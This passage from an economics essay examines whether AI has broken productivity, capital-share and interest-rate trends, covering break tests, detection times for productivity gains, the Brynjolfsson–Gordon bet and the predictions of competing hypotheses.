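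Six of the 12 indicators are at or above the 80th percentile. If each had an independent 20% chance of getting there, an average of 2.4 would do so by luck, and the chance of six or more would be only 2%. The real chance is probably higher, because three of the indicators measure the weight of computing, software or research in the capital stock and are likely to move together.

The bigger problem is that the lab uses the fitted line's 2010 value as a flat baseline instead of extending the old trend to today. An indicator that was already rising before 2010 and stays on the same trend will therefore move further and further above the range.

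The capital share, for example, would be 7.5 points above its 2010 level by 2026 if it kept rising at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year. If the simulated range had a standard deviation of two points, the share would have passed the 95th percentile in about 2017, five years before ChatGPT. According to the lab's notes, both strong indicators continue their "historical upward trend". They also closely resemble the two tests that Nordhaus marked as positive with pre-2015 data.

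The lab deliberately counts the persistence of a trend as evidence, which makes sense if the question is how closely the economy resembles one that machines could run alone. An economy in which capital receives 60% of income is closer to that state than one in which it receives 40%, however it got there. This choice makes much less sense if the question is whether AI has changed anything. To answer that, the lab would have to centre its range on the extrapolated trend.

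The same choice makes the test harder for productivity growth to pass. Growth in output per hour slowed between 1997 and 2019, so the fitted line slopes down and is higher in 2010 than in 2019. Productivity growth therefore has to recover from that slowdown before it reaches the middle of the range. This may explain why the lab rates productivity growth neutral while Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, has argued that AI investment is already producing returns.

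One of the mild indicators is arguably better evidence of a break than either strong one. Information-processing equipment fell as a share of all business equipment from 2000 until 2015 and has since climbed back to the level of the early 2000s, which one would not have expected from the old trend. But the lab measures this share at current prices. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data-centre boom has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs, so some of the latest rise in the share may reflect higher prices rather than more equipment.

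### When a smooth curve looks like a break

A break test checks more directly whether a trend has changed. A researcher fits one straight line to a series and adds up the squared errors, then splits the series at some date, fits a separate line to each part and adds up the squared errors again. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the better fit is evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than chance would explain. If the date is unknown, the researcher tries every possible date and keeps the one with the best fit. Trying many dates makes it more likely that one will fit well by chance, so the improvement has to be larger to count as evidence.

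The test can report a break where there was none. A noiseless series can speed up smoothly, with its yearly increase rising by the same amount every year. Fitting two straight lines to it instead of one still removes 94% of the squared error, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a break. The best date for the split is always halfway through the data. With data for 2000–26 it is 2013, and with ten more years of the same curve it moves to 2018.

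Climate scientists have run into this problem with global warming. One team found no detectable acceleration in data up to 2023, while another found it with over 98% confidence in data up to 2024, as Vera-Valdés (2026) describes in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*. Vera-Valdés proves that with enough data a break test will find a break in any trend that keeps getting steeper. Finding a break is therefore a good reason to think that the pace has changed, but not that it changed on a particular date.

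Vera-Valdés tests for curvature instead, by fitting:

temperature = α + λt + β × t × log(t) + effects of El Niño and the sun + error

The planet warms at a constant rate if β is zero and at an increasing rate if β is positive. Vera-Valdés repeated the test 432 times, adding one month of data each time and raising the threshold to allow for so many attempts. Acceleration became detectable in mid-2023 in one temperature record, in late 2023 in a second and in mid-2024 in a third. In two others it still wasn't detectable at the end of 2025. These dates are when there was enough evidence to detect acceleration, which can be long after it began.

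The April 2024 bend that Ho and colleagues found in AI capability could be a one-time break, after which progress will continue at the new rate, or part of a curve, on which progress will keep getting faster. Rerunning their analysis every year would be a simple way to check. If the estimated date of the bend stays in 2024, something probably happened then, perhaps the arrival of reasoning models. If the date keeps moving later, smooth acceleration is the better description.

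### How many years of data a test needs

Break tests can also miss a real change, and for national productivity this is the greater danger. Suppose growth normally varies by s percentage points from year to year (its standard deviation) and then rises permanently by d points. Averaging n years of data reduces the noise to s ÷ √n. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs:

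n = (2.49 × s ÷ d)²

The 2.49 is the sum, before rounding, of 1.64, which sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.84, which sets the chance of detection. The formula assumes that the researcher knows the old average exactly and that one year's noise is unrelated to the next year's.

The official growth rates for 2021–25 were 2.1%, −1.5%, 2.0%, 3.0% and 2.1%. Their standard deviation is 1.75 points, almost all of it due to 2022, as the table shows. The table's middle row uses an assumed value between the two official ones.

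| Variation in yearly growth | Years to detect a one-point rise | Years to detect a two-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 points (2021–25) | 19 | 4.7 |
| 1.2 points (assumed) | 9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 points (2021–25 without 2022) | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The bottom row is much too optimistic, because recessions and pandemics will happen again. The top row is probably too pessimistic. Productivity swung sharply in both directions during the pandemic, and when a bad year partly cancels out a good one, the average stabilizes faster than the formula implies. Five years of data are too few to be certain, but something like the middle row seems reasonable. In that case, even if AI raised growth by a full percentage point in 2023, economists might not be sure of it until the early 2030s.

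Uncertainty about the old average makes a rise even harder to detect. If a researcher estimates that average from the 12 years of the last business cycle, and growth varied by 1.2 points in those years too, detecting a one-point rise takes 34 years instead of nine. With variation of 1.75 points, no amount of new data would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise, because the old average is too uncertain.

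Whether the recent speed-up passes the test depends on how much growth normally varies from year to year. Output per hour has grown about 2.9% a year since early 2023, 1.4 points faster than in the last business cycle. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, an average over three and a half years has a standard error of 0.64 points. The speed-up is then 2.2 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.64. If the standard deviation is 1.75 points, the speed-up is only 1.5 standard errors and fails the test. The threshold also applies only if early 2023 was chosen as the starting point before seeing the data. The release of ChatGPT gives a reason to choose that date independently of the data, but hardly anyone expected it to raise national productivity within months.

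Revisions add more noise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and a month later the bureau revised the figure to 2.4%.

Comparing industries that use AI with those that don't could give an answer sooner. A recession hits both, so the difference in their productivity growth is steadier than the growth of either group. If that difference varied by only 0.6 points a year, a one-point gain for the AI users would be detectable in just over two years. The comparison would miss any benefit that reached both groups, such as cheaper software.

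The Stanford Digital Economy Lab does this for jobs, using payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages the gap is much smaller, with growth of 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. The gap of nearly six points among young workers is big enough to see quickly, but its cause is disputed. Other researchers have found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring, or that some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT. The payroll records also don't show whether the firms produced more.

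Some breaks, such as the jump in solved mathematics problems in 2026, are so large that we can see them without nine years of data. Breaks take longer to detect at each step from cheaper cognitive work to national output, because the effects get smaller without any matching fall in noise.

### A wager on the 2020s

Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon chose a simpler test for their public bet. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a friend and co-founder of Brynjolfsson's, quotes the terms. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thought this unlikely because growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s and would have to rise by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson expected AI to cause that rise, possibly after a dip while companies reorganised.

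Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Growth of 1.8% a year for ten years adds up to 19.5%. According to Times of Oman, output per hour had grown 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, a total of about 15.8%. The later revision that Reuters reported adds 0.3%. Reaching 19.5% would therefore take about 2.9% more growth over the remaining three and a quarter years, or 0.9% a year. Rounding in the published average could move that annual rate by about 0.1 percentage points either way.

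So Brynjolfsson would win the bet even if growth immediately fell back to the 1.1% of the 2010s, which Gordon cited as a reason for pessimism. If growth returned to the 1.5% of the last business cycle, his chance of winning would be about 83% if yearly variation were 1.2 percentage points and 74% if it were 1.75. The 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* put his chance at 66%, which looks a little low.

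If Brynjolfsson wins the bet, that would be weak evidence about AI, because the bet concerns the rate of growth and not its cause. Carollo and colleagues think AI has had little effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson, expects him to win but credits the machine learning of the 2010s, and considers generative AI too young to show up in the national figures. If Rock is right, a win would be stronger evidence about the effects of older AI than about those of language models.

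The threshold was also too low to test for a break, because it was below the average since 1947. A bet on growth above 3.5% a year from 2027 to 2036 would be much more informative, since neither the post-war boom nor the computer surge reached that pace.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The three main hypotheses predict different results for several data series, though no single series can settle the question. The first hypothesis is that AI continues the old trend, as the latest in a line of information technologies. The second is that it brings a large one-off gain, and the third is that growth keeps accelerating.

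Tests based on prices and tasks provide the earliest evidence, but they don't distinguish well between the last two hypotheses, since both require AI that is cheap and capable. The most useful price would be that of a finished task, but no good data series for it exists yet.

Firms should be easier to study now than later. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so researchers can still compare heavy users with them. That comparison group will disappear once nearly every firm relies on AI, much as METR ran short of developers willing to work without it.

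TFP comes closest to measuring what people mean by a productivity break, but its yearly variation hides small effects. If TFP growth varies by 1.2 percentage points from year to year, detecting the gain of 0.7 points a year that Aghion and Bunel forecast would take 18 years. Detecting Acemoglu's forecast gain of less than 0.1 points a year would take about 2,000 years. National data could show that Acemoglu was too pessimistic, but they could not realistically confirm his forecast.

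Real interest rates could rise before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more, and more productive machines also raise what borrowers can afford to pay. In the simplest textbook model, each extra point of expected growth raises the real interest rate by about one point, so a widespread belief that growth would soon go from 2% to 10% would raise it by about eight. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds rates elevated but not clearly outside their historical range, which suggests that investors don't expect growth that fast. They could be wrong, and rates also respond to government borrowing and central banks. If capital turns out to be a poor substitute for labour, its returns should eventually fall as it accumulates.

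The TFP dates in the table come from the calculations above, assuming any change began in 2023. The other dates are rough judgements.

| Measure | The old trend continues | One-off gain | Growth keeps accelerating | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a finished task | Falls about 40% a year or less | Falls much faster for some years, then slows | Keeps falling faster than computing ever did | 2027–29 |
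| Tasks | AI does parts of jobs, and people check them | AI does most computer work, and people do the rest | AI does nearly everything, including physical work and research | 2027–30 |
| Firms | Heavy users of AI grow no faster than similar firms | Heavy users pull ahead until others catch up | The lead keeps widening, with few extra staff | 2028–31, while some firms still use little AI |
| TFP growth | 0.6–1.0% a year | One or two points higher for about a decade | Higher in each decade than in the last | Two-point rise: by 2028; one-point rise: 2032–42; whether it lasts: 2040s |
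| Capital share of income | Rises about 0.5 points a year | Rises faster, then levels off or falls | Heads towards 100% | Early 2030s |
| Real interest rates | Stay within their past range | Rise modestly during the investment boom | Rise by several points, probably before growth does | At any time, but with many other possible causes |
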